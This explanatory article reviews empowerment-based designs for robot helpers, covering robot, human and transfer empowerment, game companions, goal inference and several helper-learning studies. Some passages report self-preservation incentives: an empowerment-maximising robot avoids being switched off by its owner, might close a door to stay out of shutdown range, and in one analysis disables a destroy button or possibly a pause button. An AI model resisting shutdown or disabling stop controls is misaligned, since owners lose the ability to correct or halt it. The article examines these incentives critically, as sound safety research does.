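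The capacity formula can produce different behaviour in two robots that differ only in their motors. Salge and colleagues found that with a more powerful motor, the controller could leave the pendulum hanging at the bottom. More power can change which state scores higher. Suppose one state has a single direction with a gain of 10, and another has two directions with gains of 3 each. With a power limit of 0.1, the first state scores 0.50 bits and the second 0.20. With a limit of 10, the first scores 3.33 and the second 4.00. The weak agent scores higher where one kind of action has a large effect, while the strong agent scores higher where two kinds of action each have a smaller effect.

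In 2013 Leu and colleagues used robot empowerment on a physical robot that followed a person around a room with obstacles. According to Salge and Polani, the robot learned a forward model of how its surroundings responded to its actions, and combined a map of its empowerment with a hard-coded instruction to follow. It kept away from walls and did not enter a narrow passage between itself and the person, where it would have had little room to move. Avoiding the passage was sensible for a machine that can get stuck, but would have been a fault if the person had needed the robot on the other side. The experiment shows that robot empowerment can steer a robot around obstacles, but we learn little from it about how robot empowerment works around people, because the forward model left out the person's behaviour.

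### Why the robot keeps away from people

A robot's forward model has to include people if they can change the results of its actions. Salge and Polani simulated a robot and a person in a room with obstacles, using 2,000 random paths to represent where the person might go in the next three steps. The robot's empowerment dropped near the person because her movements made the results of its actions uncertain. They acted as noise, like the 10% of reversed choices in the earlier example.

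The safety shutdown made the drop much steeper. Within the shutdown distance the robot could not act, so its empowerment was zero. Its empowerment was also lower just outside that distance, because the person might walk towards it. Suppose a robot could reach 13 cells, but there is an even chance that someone will trigger its shutdown before it moves. If its sensors can register the shutdown, its empowerment falls by half, from 3.70 to 1.85 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore move away from the person.

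When Salge and Polani gave the robot a better forward model, which predicted more accurately that the person was heading to the upper left, the area of low empowerment shifted in that direction. The robot could then keep more control close to her by staying behind her. A robot that is still learning has a harder time, because people whose habits it hasn't learned yet lower its empowerment in the same way as people who are truly unpredictable. It also keeps away from people it can't predict, which gives it fewer chances to learn how they move. Salge and Polani suggest that such robots may need a period of organised socialisation, somewhat like young animals.

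Guckelsberger and colleagues met the same problem in 2016 with a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game. The companion's forward model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so the companion never stood in the player's line of fire. The researchers fixed this by adding a "trust" assumption that ruled out any action by the player that would destroy all of the companion's empowerment. Salge and Polani think the assumption would also let a real robot concentrate on actual threats. It seems less suitable for a home, because the resident will sometimes stop the robot, and a forward model that rules this out would be wrong.

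Some of the avoidance comes from a shortcut in the calculation. Most methods fix the whole action sequence in advance, ignoring anything the robot would observe before the last step. If the resident might step left or right, every fixed route past her is risky, but a robot that watched her and then took the free side would get past reliably. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop definition, in which each action can depend on everything observed so far. This definition would account for the robot's ability to react, but it would require more computation and would not remove the effect of the shutdown.

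### A robot that protects its own control

Salge and Polani regard robot empowerment as a substitute for Asimov's Third Law, because a broken or disabled robot has no empowerment. Designers therefore don't have to add a separate penalty for breaking down. But the formula doesn't distinguish between falling down the stairs and being switched off by the owner, so it gives the robot a reason to avoid both.

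This resembles a wider worry about artificial agents. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) argues mathematically that keeping options open tends to be the best policy for a wide range of goals. Shutdown closes off options, so agents with very different goals would tend to avoid it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that this doesn't yet establish a threat to people, because the further claim that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture without an extended argument.

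The objection also applies to a household robot, which looks a few steps ahead and would mostly keep its distance. But the first part of the argument is stronger for a robot that maximises its own empowerment, because its goal is the ability to act. An agent with some other goal avoids shutdown only if staying on helps with that goal.

The robot could also gain control by taking it from someone. Salge and Polani observe that when one agent fully controls something, such as the robot's position, no other agent can have any control over it. If closing a door would keep the resident too far away to trigger the shutdown, a robot might score higher with the door closed, even though she wanted it open. Salge and Polani therefore combine robot empowerment with *human empowerment*, which concerns the person's own options, and *transfer empowerment*, which concerns her influence on the robot.

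### Choosing the horizon and the sensors

To use empowerment, designers have to choose how far ahead the robot looks and what it senses. These choices determine what counts as an option.

With a horizon of one step, an agent in a small room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field, because only walls directly beside it matter. A very long horizon can also make places indistinguishable. In a maze of 100 connected cells, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere, and it has no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because nothing in the world makes a difference to an all-powerful agent. Chung and colleagues found that their controller was very sensitive to the horizon and that looking further ahead did not always improve it.

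The horizon can also change where a robot stands. Ji and colleagues computed empowerment in grid rooms divided by a wall with a door. In one of these rooms, empowerment was highest in the middle of each half with a short horizon, and in the doorway with a longer one, since an agent there can quickly reach either side. The doorway would be a good place to wait for a robot alone in a building, but it is one of the worst in a home because everyone else needs to get through.

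The choice of sensors affects empowerment just as much. Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the middle of a grid and compared four agents. For an agent that could push the box and sense its position, empowerment was highest near the box, because pushing it led to new outcomes. For an agent that could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was the same in every cell. When the box was immovable, empowerment was lower beside it because it blocked the agent's movement, whether or not the agent could sense it. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) states the general principle that an agent's empowerment over its observations is limited by what its sensors can distinguish.

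Designers can choose which parts of the future state an agent seeks to control. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a matrix in the empowerment calculation. If the laundry robot's calculation includes only its own position, it will try to preserve its freedom to move, and the vase will matter only as an obstacle. If the calculation also includes the vase's position, the robot will try to preserve its ability to push the vase. In both cases, the designer has decided whether the vase counts without writing a rule about vases.

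Empowerment counts differences whether or not they matter to anyone, so more sensitive sensors do not solve the problem. Ji and colleagues proved that in a world with discrete states, high empowerment guarantees a certain average ability to handle later tasks, provided that the tasks favour no states over others. The guarantee fails if some states matter more, and it fails in continuous worlds, where an agent can have unlimited empowerment over results that are all practically the same. A robot that sensed its position to a fraction of a millimetre could distinguish thousands of places to stand in the hallway, and in most of them it would block the resident's way.

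## Applying the measure to the person beside the robot

A robot that looks after only its own options has no reason to keep out of anyone's way. Salge and Polani address this by keeping the formula but changing whose actions and whose sensors go into it. The robot still chooses only its own actions, but now partly for their effect on the person beside it.

### What the person can still do

*Human empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to what she later senses. The robot calculates her empowerment in the state that each of its available actions would lead to, then takes the action that leaves her with the most empowerment.

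Suppose a person stands at the closed end of a corridor one cell wide. She can move one cell per step or stay where she is. The robot looks two steps ahead and assumes it will stand still while she moves.

| Where the robot is | Cells she can reach | Human empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the next cell | 1 | 0 bits |
| Two cells away | 2 | 1 bit |
| Gone | 3 | 1.58 bits |

A robot that maximises her empowerment backs away, although nobody gave it a rule about blocking corridors. But it may stop too soon. If it stops three cells away, she can reach the same three cells in two steps as if it had left, so her two-step empowerment is 1.58 bits either way. If the robot is still inside the corridor, she is trapped, but the two-step measure doesn't reflect this. With a three-step horizon, her empowerment would be lower if the robot stayed, because she could reach only three cells instead of four.

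The figures also depend on the robot standing still. If it is two cells away but always backs up one cell when she steps towards it, she can reach all three cells, as she could if the robot were gone. By this measure, a laundry robot that reliably backed up in the hallway would not reduce the resident's options, provided it had room to back up.

Salge and Polani simulated a less obvious case, in which a laser beam across a room stops a person from getting past. The robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. They calculated the person's empowerment for every position the robot could take. It was highest when the robot stood towards the right-hand wall, where the beam came from, because she could then walk through to the rest of the room. It was low when the robot stood next to her and got in her way. When the robot was far away, its exact position made no difference, because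 it couldn't affect her within the horizon.

Blocking the beam became worthwhile for the robot only when the person was close enough to pass. Salge told Quanta Magazine that the incentive grows as the person approaches, as if she were signalling that she wants to cross. That reading is generous, since the formula would give the same result for someone who had walked over to look at the beam. The robot would also block a beam meant to keep people away from a dangerous machine, unless the forward model included the machine and the horizon was long enough to cover the injury.

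Salge and Polani offered their simulations as a proof of principle, not a full account of ethical behaviour. They assumed that the robot already had an adequate forward model. Salge said in an interview that they had not put the method on a real robot because the channel capacity is hard to compute far ahead in a rich environment.

Salge's Scientific American essay *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans* applies the idea to everyday actions. Opening a locked door for someone increases her empowerment, restraining her reduces it for a while, and seriously hurting her could remove it altogether. A robot would therefore avoid pushing people in general but might push someone out of the way of a falling object. Winfield's consequence engine made a similar choice in the example of the hole, but only because people had scored a collision as less bad than a fall. A robot using human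 empowerment would instead rank the outcomes by how much the person could still do afterwards.

The locked door is a less comfortable example, because opening it gives the resident more places to go, whatever the reason for the lock. The visitor behind the bedroom door might object, but the calculation counts only the resident's options.

### Keeping the robot within the person's influence

A robot guided only by its own empowerment and the person's has no reason to stay near the person, and could satisfy both measures by moving away. Its own empowerment falls when it is near someone it can't predict, and the person's empowerment is unaffected by a robot on the far side of the room.

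Salge and Polani therefore add *transfer empowerment*, the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another agent's sensors. They propose measuring it from the person to the robot. A robot that maximises it stays where her actions can affect what it senses. They call this "operational proximity" because it need not mean physical closeness. A person has more influence over a robot she can direct from across a room than over one beside her that does not respond to her.

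In one simulation, the person could influence the robot only by triggering its safety shutdown. Transfer empowerment was slightly higher in a ring around her at about the shutdown distance. If the robot is moving just outside this distance, she can stop it by stepping towards it or let it carry on by stepping back. She therefore decides which of two positions it ends up in, which gives her up to 1 bit of transfer empowerment. If the robot is much further away, nothing she does in the next few steps will stop it.

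The shutdown was a simple substitute for richer kinds of influence. It would be an odd guide to manners if designers took it literally, because a robot that sought out this ring would stay at the edge of the range within which a person could switch it off.

In another simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it had a direct line of sight to her. Transfer empowerment was now high wherever the robot could see her without being so close that it shut down. On an open grid, she can reach 13 cells in two steps, and a robot that copies each step can also end up in 13 different cells. Her transfer empowerment is 3.70 bits, so she has as much control over the robot's position as over her own.

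The person's influence passes through the robot's behaviour. She moves, the robot detects the movement, and its policy makes it move in response. The robot can therefore increase her influence by improving its own reactions, which is one of Salge and Polani's reasons for running the channel from person to robot. If the channel ran the other way, increasing the influence would require the person to react more reliably to the robot, and Salge and Polani don't want to burden her with that.

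Their other reason is that a robot that seeks out the ring of higher transfer empowerment gives up some control to her, because the ring lies exactly where the robot's own empowerment starts to drop. A robot that maximised its influence on her would have the opposite incentive, because it could raise its score by standing where it could block her path and so change what she senses.

### Can people learn a robot's reactions as commands?

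If a robot always reacts to a movement in the same way, people can learn the connection and make the movement on purpose. Salge and Polani call such movements "proto-gestures" and suggest that people could build a command language from them. They admit that this is far from giving a robot verbal orders.

The formula gives higher scores for consistent reactions, whatever those reactions are. A robot that moved in the opposite direction every time the person moved would also give her 3.70 bits. So would a robot that went north when she went east and stood still when she went south, as long as each of her five moves had its own reaction. There are 120 ways to pair five moves with five reactions, and all of them score the same. The pairing the robot uses is a convention that the person has to discover.

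Some evidence suggests that people and machines can settle on such a mapping quickly. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) studied interfaces that translate a user's raw signals, such as muscle activity, into the actions of a robot or computer. Their interface started with a random mapping. While users attempted tasks, the researchers trained it to increase the mutual information between the users' signals and the changes that followed, without telling it what the tasks were or whether it had done well. It learned a usable mapping after less than 30 minutes of training with a person. This is close to what Salge and Polani have in mind, except that the users knew they were giving commands and the interface was adapting to them.

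Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, studied the harder case for the user, in which the robot's convention is fixed and the person has to adapt. Participants used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards an object. The robot tried to infer which object they wanted, then helped them reach it. It treated each push of the joystick as evidence:

new belief in an object ∝ (probability of that push if the person wants the object) × (old belief)

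An exaggerated push to one side is often more informative than a push straight at the object. Suppose a soup can stands just to the left of a notepad, and the robot starts out thinking the person is equally likely to want either. To use invented numbers, the robot expects a push straight at the can 50% of the time from someone who wants the can and 40% of the time from someone who wants the notepad. That push raises its belief that the person wants the can to only 56%. If the robot expects a push well to the left 30% of the time from someone who wants the can and 5% of the time from someone who wants the notepad, the exaggerated push raises that belief to 86%. People who know this can make themselves understood with fewer pushes.

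Jonnavittula and Losey compared three ways of learning the convention, with 27 participants split into groups of nine. In the first group, the robot behaved consistently and participants worked out the convention by trial and error. The second group also got written descriptions of the convention, such as a tip to push "left and down" for the notepad. For the third group, the robot demonstrated the convention by guiding the arm along the kind of exaggerated path that would have been most informative to it, within a limit on how far the path could deviate from the best route.

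In the first of the study's three parts, participants reached for a soup can or a notepad in three layouts, each with the objects closer together than the last. They had three tries at each layout. A participant succeeded by completing the task with fewer joystick inputs than the average across all participants. The group that saw demonstrations did significantly better than the trial-and-error group in all three layouts, and better than the group with written tips in the second and third.

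In the second part, participants steered the arm to objects in a new layout without help from the robot. In every group, their pushes were only 2% to 4% more informative than before the training. Jonnavittula and Losey had expected people to carry the convention over to new scenes, but this result did not support that expectation. They suggest that participants may have seen no need to exaggerate when the arm simply went where they pushed it.

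The third part used a stranger convention, in which small side-to-side movements meant opening a drawer and larger ones meant reaching for the can. The demonstration group again did best, while the others struggled to learn the convention. Across the study, eight of the nine people who saw demonstrations adapted after one or two interactions. The ninth never adapted and pushed the joystick the opposite way to cancel the robot's guidance.

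The trial-and-error group is the closest match to Salge and Polani's claim because it had only a consistent robot to learn from, and it did worse than the group that saw demonstrations. People may still be able to learn a robot's reactions unaided, since participants had only a few tries and the success score measured their efficiency relative to other participants, not whether they could get the robot to do the job. But the result suggests that a robot with arbitrary reactions should also teach them to people. Transfer empowerment gives it no direct reason to do so, because the formula measures what a person could do with the best choice of actions and ignores whether she knows which actions those are. In a home, people also move around for their own reasons, so a robot that treats every movement as a command will often react to someone who wasn't addressing it.

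*Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation* (2022) later proposed transfer empowerment as an extra incentive for artificial agents that learn together, with no people involved. Such agents can settle into fixed routines that work only as long as their partners don't change. The incentive instead favours policies that respond to what a partner does.

### A companion in a dungeon game

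The most detailed demonstration of the three measures working together comes from a video game. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, built a computer-controlled companion for a player who fights through rooms joined by corridors. The characters take turns, and each can move one step, shoot or do nothing. The companion looks two steps ahead and picks the action with the highest expected value of

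0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's own empowerment

In this work, transfer empowerment ran from the companion to the player, the direction that Salge and Polani advised against a year later.

When the companion maximized only its own empowerment, it stayed in the middle of a room and did not enter a corridor, where it could move in only two directions. When transfer empowerment was weighted at 0.3 or more, it followed the player through. The companion avoided crowding the player because her empowerment was low when it stood directly in front of, behind or beside her. It stayed diagonal to her instead and either led or followed.

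When an enemy was about to shoot the player, the companion shot the enemy first, even if the enemy posed no threat to the companion. The companion did this with any positive weight on the player's empowerment, but with a weight of zero it had no reason to protect her.

The researchers then had enemies threaten both characters at once. If the hit would only wound the player, the companion got out of danger first and let her take it. It then killed the enemy attacking her, followed by its own attacker. If the player had only one health point left and the hit would have killed her, the companion sacrificed itself to save her. Asimov's ranking would not have allowed the first choice, because a robot may not protect itself by letting a person come to harm. But the choice made sense for the player, who lost a little health and kept the companion's protection.

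The original formula needed two corrections before the companion behaved this well. In the game, as in many others, a character with one health point can do everything that a healthy one can. The companion therefore ignored injuries unless it predicted that the player would die within two steps. Salge told Quanta Magazine that the companion did little to prevent the loss of the first eight or nine of ten health points and sometimes shot the player, because this didn't change the score. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by making actions fail more often as a character's health fell, so that every wound immediately reduced empowerment.

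The other correction, the "trust" assumption, stopped the companion from fleeing the player's line of fire. The companion still took into account player actions that were unlikely to kill it. Guckelsberger and colleagues regard the health correction as a shortcut that a longer lookahead would make unnecessary, but they think some form of trust is essential for supportive behaviour.

Both corrections added knowledge to the model that the formula could not supply, namely that wounds matter and that the player is a friend. The researchers chose the weights by trial and error and judged the results by watching the companion in a handful of purpose-built scenes. They left the question of whether people would enjoy playing with it for later. The work shows that one formula can produce recognisably helpful behaviour in a small, orderly world, but it does not show that it would do so in a kitchen.

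Helpfulness also depends on whether the robot acts to increase or decrease the person's empowerment. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018) describes game characters that increase their own empowerment and decrease the player's, which makes them adversaries.

### Combining the three measures

Salge and Polani match each measure to one of Asimov's laws, though they claim to capture only the intuitions behind the laws, not the exact behaviour.

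| Asimov's law | Measure | Channel | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: don't harm people or let them come to harm | Human empowerment | Person's actions to person's sensors | Keeps out of her way, removes obstacles and threats |
| Second: obey orders | Transfer empowerment | Person's actions to robot's sensors | Stays within her influence, reacts consistently |
| Third: protect yourself | Robot empowerment | Robot's actions to robot's sensors | Avoids damage, shutdown and tight spaces |

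The match is weakest for the Second Law, since a robot that consistently did the opposite of what it was told would still have high transfer empowerment. Human and transfer empowerment would also be the same number if the person and the robot could both sense everything in the room, so in the room simulations Salge and Polani had each of them sense only its own position. They wanted separate measures because they expected one bit of human empowerment to be worth more than one bit of transfer empowerment.

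If the measures were ranked as Asimov ranked his laws, the robot would maximise human empowerment and use the other two measures only to break ties, so they would hardly ever count. Exact ties are rare with a quantity that varies continuously, and Salge and Polani expected human empowerment almost always to differ at least slightly between the robot's options. A robot that could leave the resident with 5.00 bits by standing still or 5.01 bits by throwing itself down the stairs would have to choose the stairs. Guckelsberger and colleagues, including Salge, had suggested this kind of ranking a year earlier as an alternative to hand-picked weights.

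A weighted sum avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the weights, because measuring everything in bits doesn't determine how many of the companion's bits are worth one of the player's. Suppose a companion can shield the player, which leaves the player with 3 bits and the companion with none, or dodge, which leaves the player with 2 bits and the companion with 3. If transfer empowerment is the same either way, weights of 0.5 for the player and 0.2 for the companion give 1.5 for shielding and 1.6 for dodging, so the companion dodges. With weights of 0.6 and 0.1, the scores are 1.8 and 1.5, so it shields the player.

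People build robots to increase their own options, so a robot that breaks down or stops responding will eventually reduce those options. Salge and Polani therefore conjectured, but did not test, that a robot maximising human empowerment over a long enough horizon would look after itself and stay responsive without separate measures for either. The horizon would then determine the trade-off, and nobody would have to pick weights.

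The nearest thing to a test is a mathematical analysis. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticise channel capacity because it ignores whether people can reach their *goals*, how often they make mistakes and which social norms they follow. Their replacement starts from the probability C(g) that a person attains each possible goal g, reduced for delay. With the setting they favour, her power is

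I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

If the person can attain any of four goals for certain, her power is 2 bits, the same value empowerment would give. If she has only a 50% chance of attaining each, her power is 0 bits, because squaring the probabilities gives unreliable options less weight. The robot maximises a long-term total of this power.

Heitzig and Potham worked out what such a robot would do in several very small models. It would carry out orders but sometimes ask for confirmation first, since the person may have made a mistake. In one example, the person chooses wrongly 10% of the time, and the robot waits for her to confirm once. In another, the robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. It would usually leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button, because once destroyed it could never help her again.

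This supports part of the conjecture, because obedience and self-protection both follow from concern for human power alone. However, the robot's self-protection does not follow Asimov's ranking. Under his laws, a person can order a robot to destroy itself, because the Second Law outranks the Third. Heitzig and Potham's robot would take that choice away from her to preserve her future options. It might also disable the pause button if it were helpful enough to her, so more useful robots could be harder to stop.

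The analysis uses a different measure from Salge and Polani's and involves no experiments, so it doesn't settle what long-horizon empowerment would do. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), gives reinforcement learning algorithms for approximating long-term human power, which would make simulations possible.

### Modelling the person and her future

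Salge and Polani accept that it is not trivial for a robot to recognise a person and model what she can do and perceive, but they argue that designers need to solve this problem only once. With a reliable detector of people and a rough model of their senses and movements, a robot can apply the same formula in a great many situations, unlike a rule that covers only corridors.

One rough model of a person will not fit everybody. A robot that assumes people can step over a laundry basket will leave it in the path of someone who uses a wheelchair, and calculate that she has lost nothing. The model of her senses matters as much. If it includes only her position, the robot will protect her freedom to move but have no reason to leave the light on while she reads. Salge and Polani acknowledge that the choice of which human senses to model determines which of a person's abilities the robot protects.

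A short horizon creates a different problem, because some restrictions benefit people later. Salge and Polani give the example of environmental laws, which limit what people may do now to prevent long-term damage. Similarly, a robot that looks a few steps ahead would calculate that opening a stair gate gives a toddler more places to go, unless it also predicted the fall. Salge and Polani reply that the method is best suited to avoiding obstruction and immediate harm, and that the formula allows a longer horizon. In practice, this would require faster methods and probably planning at several levels of detail.

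It would also weaken one of the idea's attractions. Salge contrasts his approach with the film *I, Robot*, in which robots confine people for their own protection. His robots should not do this, because confinement reduces empowerment. In *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017), a press release about the work, he says that people don't want to be "oppressively protected". His argument holds for a robot that looks a few seconds ahead. But someone who breaks a hip on the stairs has fewer options for months, and a robot that looked months ahead could calculate that keeping her off the stairs would preserve more of her options. Heitzig and Potham expect something similar from their long-term measure, though they did not analyse it formally. Their robot would give people the means to harm themselves only if it predicted that they most probably wouldn't, so a robot with a cautious enough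 forward model could withhold a kitchen knife or the car keys.

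## Helping a person without guessing the goal

Most research on robot helpers uses *goal inference*, a more direct approach than human empowerment. The robot watches a person's actions to work out what she is trying to do, then helps her do it. This works well unless the robot gets the goal wrong.

### Inferring a goal from actions

The robot starts with a list of goals the person might have and gives each one a probability. It updates these probabilities whenever the person acts, as Jonnavittula and Losey's joystick robot did with the soup can and the notepad.

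Once one goal is likely enough, the robot starts to help. If the person is steering a robot arm, the robot often blends its own movement with hers:

a = α·a_R + (1 − α)·a_H

Here a_H is the movement she commands, a_R is the movement that would serve the inferred goal, and α is the robot's share, between 0 and 1.

Because the robot rescales the probabilities to add up to one, it can become almost certain of the wrong goal when the right one isn't on its list. Suppose the list contains only a cup and a plate, but the person wants a spoon lying beside the cup. Each of her movements is three times as likely from someone who wants the cup as from someone who wants the plate. If the robot began by considering both goals equally likely, after three movements it is 96% sure that she wants the cup.

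In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the list of possible goals by having a language model read a description of the scene and keep proposing new ones. For example, it can add putting food in the oven once someone has opened the oven door. The robot helps only when it is more than 80% confident in one goal, and even then it contributes only a tenth of the blended movement. If the person's movements go against every listed goal, the robot gives them back full control.

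Twelve people used a joystick to do household tasks with a physical robot arm, and 11 preferred this system to the alternatives. With it, they were about as fast and successful as with the plain joystick, but spent less time steering. Users complained that one alternative, which takes over completely once it has predicted a goal, "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Using a better list and taking less control evidently help, but that list came from a language model, which a robot without language doesn't have.

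Some people also have no settled goal. Researchers often model assistance as an *assistance game*, in which the robot is unsure what the person values and learns it from her behaviour. Heitzig and Potham point out that this assumes she has a true utility function, a consistent scoring of outcomes, and that the robot can identify it. Someone wandering into the kitchen to see what there is for lunch may not have such a function.

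### Clearing a path instead

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed helping people by raising their empowerment. They imagine a robot that operates four doors. A person is heading for door C, but the robot infers that she wants B and opens only that one. A robot that maximised her empowerment would open both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase her empowerment, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

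The method also affects how much the person does for herself. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could carry her past them or move them aside. Du and colleagues designed their helper to clear the path and let her walk, though they accept that carrying her may sometimes be more appropriate.

Their helper learns by trial and error to maximise

reward = general reward + c × human empowerment

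The general reward covers things like avoiding collisions, and c is a weight that the designers choose. Empowerment takes too long to compute while a person waits, so the designers devised a faster stand-in. The program simulates several random action sequences from the current state and measures the variance of where they end. If four runs end at 1, 3, 5 and 7 metres along a line, the variance is 5. If they end at 3, 4, 4 and 5 metres, it is 0.5, so the first state scores higher. The stand-in would also give a high score if gusts of wind scattered the end points, so it works only when noise is small and similar everywhere.

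Du and colleagues compared these methods with goal inference in a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person. She always tried to move straight towards her goal, but only the helper could move the blocks. They ran 100 trials in each setting and counted a trial as a failure if she hadn't reached her goal after 1,000 steps. The average step counts in brackets cover only successful trials.

| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
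|---|---|---|
| Inference, two possible goals including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Inference, two possible goals, right one missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Inference, every square a possible goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Human empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
| Variance stand-in | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
| Helper that knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |

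Goal inference failed when the helper put a block on top of the person's goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no new information about the goal, so it left the block there. This happened even when the helper's list of possible goals included every square, so a complete list isn't enough if the helper acts before narrowing it down.

Inference with a short, correct list was faster than empowerment, but rare failures could easily cancel that advantage. In the centre setting, it saved 2.23 steps per trial, while a failure added about 1,000. Inference would have to fail less than about once in 450 trials to be faster on average. The 1,000-step limit is arbitrary, however, and a real person would complain much sooner. A better inference method might also treat the person's waiting as evidence. Du and colleagues note that a helper could recover from such a failure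 by switching to empowerment, because moving the block would give the person more places to go.

### The lunar lander study

Du and colleagues then tested the stand-in with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. Two copilot programs received the craft's position and speed and the player's last 20 commands, but not the location of the flags. They changed a command only when they predicted that another would be clearly better. One copilot learned from the game's rewards alone, while the other also received a small bonus for states from which 10 random simulated flights ended far apart.

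Each participant played 50 rounds with each copilot. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that received the bonus. They also agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their control over the craft higher with it (4.7 out of 7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Participants' comments suggest that the second copilot steadied the craft but gave them less control over the side thrusters.

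The researchers also used simulated pilots with different faults. A pilot that gave the wrong command 30% of the time landed in 8.5% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the bonus. A pilot that tended to repeat its last command landed in about 38% of rounds with or without the bonus.

The study is good evidence that the bonus helped people land, but weaker evidence that it preserved their control. The pilot and the copilot steer the same craft, and the bonus depends on where the craft could go, regardless of who is steering. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a landed craft has few places left to go. The study didn't compare empowerment with a copilot given a list of possible landing sites, so the only direct comparison with goal inference is the one using the simulated person in the grid.

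### Counting another agent's choices

AvE needs a simulator in which the helper can try out the other agent's actions. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn by watching. They call the agent that it helps the *leader*, and they measure the leader's choice in three ways:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader can reach in n steps.
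- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, given how the leader normally behaves.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

A leader that makes each of four moves equally often has 2 bits of immediate choice, and one that always makes the same move has none. The helper learns to maximise the leader's choice over time. When it uses entropic choice, the calculation excludes variety caused by the helper's own actions, because otherwise the helper could raise its score by wandering about.

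Entropic choice is easier to estimate than empowerment, but it also counts noise. If a leader's left and right moves are reversed half the time, the leader has 1 bit of entropic choice but no control over where it goes. A weakness of immediate choice is that a helper in a home could get a higher score when a person is undecided, because someone who knows exactly what she wants acts predictably.

The first tests used two small grids. In one, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In the other, the apple was at the end of a corridor and the helper just had to keep out of the way. A helper that looked 12 steps ahead and gave enough weight to the future succeeded in both. But in the second grid, a helper that didn't look as far ahead blocked the corridor entrance, because the corridor was a dead end where the leader would have had fewer choices.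 A home robot could block someone from a bathroom for the same reason, since bathrooms are often dead ends.

Franzmeyer and colleagues ran AvE in the same grids with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. AvE opened the door only with a horizon of 3, and it blocked the corridor with horizons of 3 and 12, so none of the three worked in both grids. The researchers suspect this is because the stand-in includes the helper's own empowerment as well as the leader's.

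In larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice because it took less computation. One game required two agents to pick each apple together, and the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained on immediate choice protected the leader better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. The researchers think this is because the choice measure gives feedback at every moment, while the reward changes only when a pursuer catches the leader or the leader leaves the arena.

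These results involved no people. In the larger games, the researchers also used the leader's policy to calculate how much choice the leader had, which a household robot couldn't do with a resident. The games therefore don't show that a helper could estimate choice by watching.

### Learning which actions make a difference

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, extended the idea to more complicated settings. Their helper maximises effective empowerment, the influence a person has when she behaves as she normally does. For one of her actions and one later state, the basic quantity is

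log₂ [p(later state | her action) / p(later state)]

Both probabilities also depend on the current state and the helper's action. Suppose a soup is ready a minute later 80% of the time if she adds an onion now, but only 20% of the time overall. The ratio is 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2 bits. Averaging this logarithm over her actions and their results gives the mutual information between them. The helper adds up this average over time, giving later moments less weight.

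Nobody gives the helper these probabilities. It learns them with neural networks that turn situations into lists of numbers:

1. One network represents the current situation together with the actions of the person and the helper.
2. Another represents the same situation without the person's action.
3. A third represents a later state.

During training, the networks learn to pick, from a batch of states, the one that actually followed each situation. The program can then compare how well a later state matches the situation with and without the person's action included. The difference shows how much more likely the action made that state, and the helper learns by trial and error to increase this difference. The helper needs no simulator or list of goals, but it must detect what the person is doing.

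Myers and colleagues also proved that high effective empowerment guarantees the person a certain average reward if the helper looks far enough ahead and every state is reachable. Like Ji and colleagues' guarantee for ordinary empowerment, this one holds only if goals favour no states over others. Real goals do favour some states, since hardly anyone wants the plates on the floor. The guarantee also covers only an average over possible goals, so the helper may not help with the goal the person has now.

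In the grid with blocks, the new method did about as well as AvE with two blocks, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than a helper that moved at random. The researchers then tested the method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The "human" cook was a program trained by imitation. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

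| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

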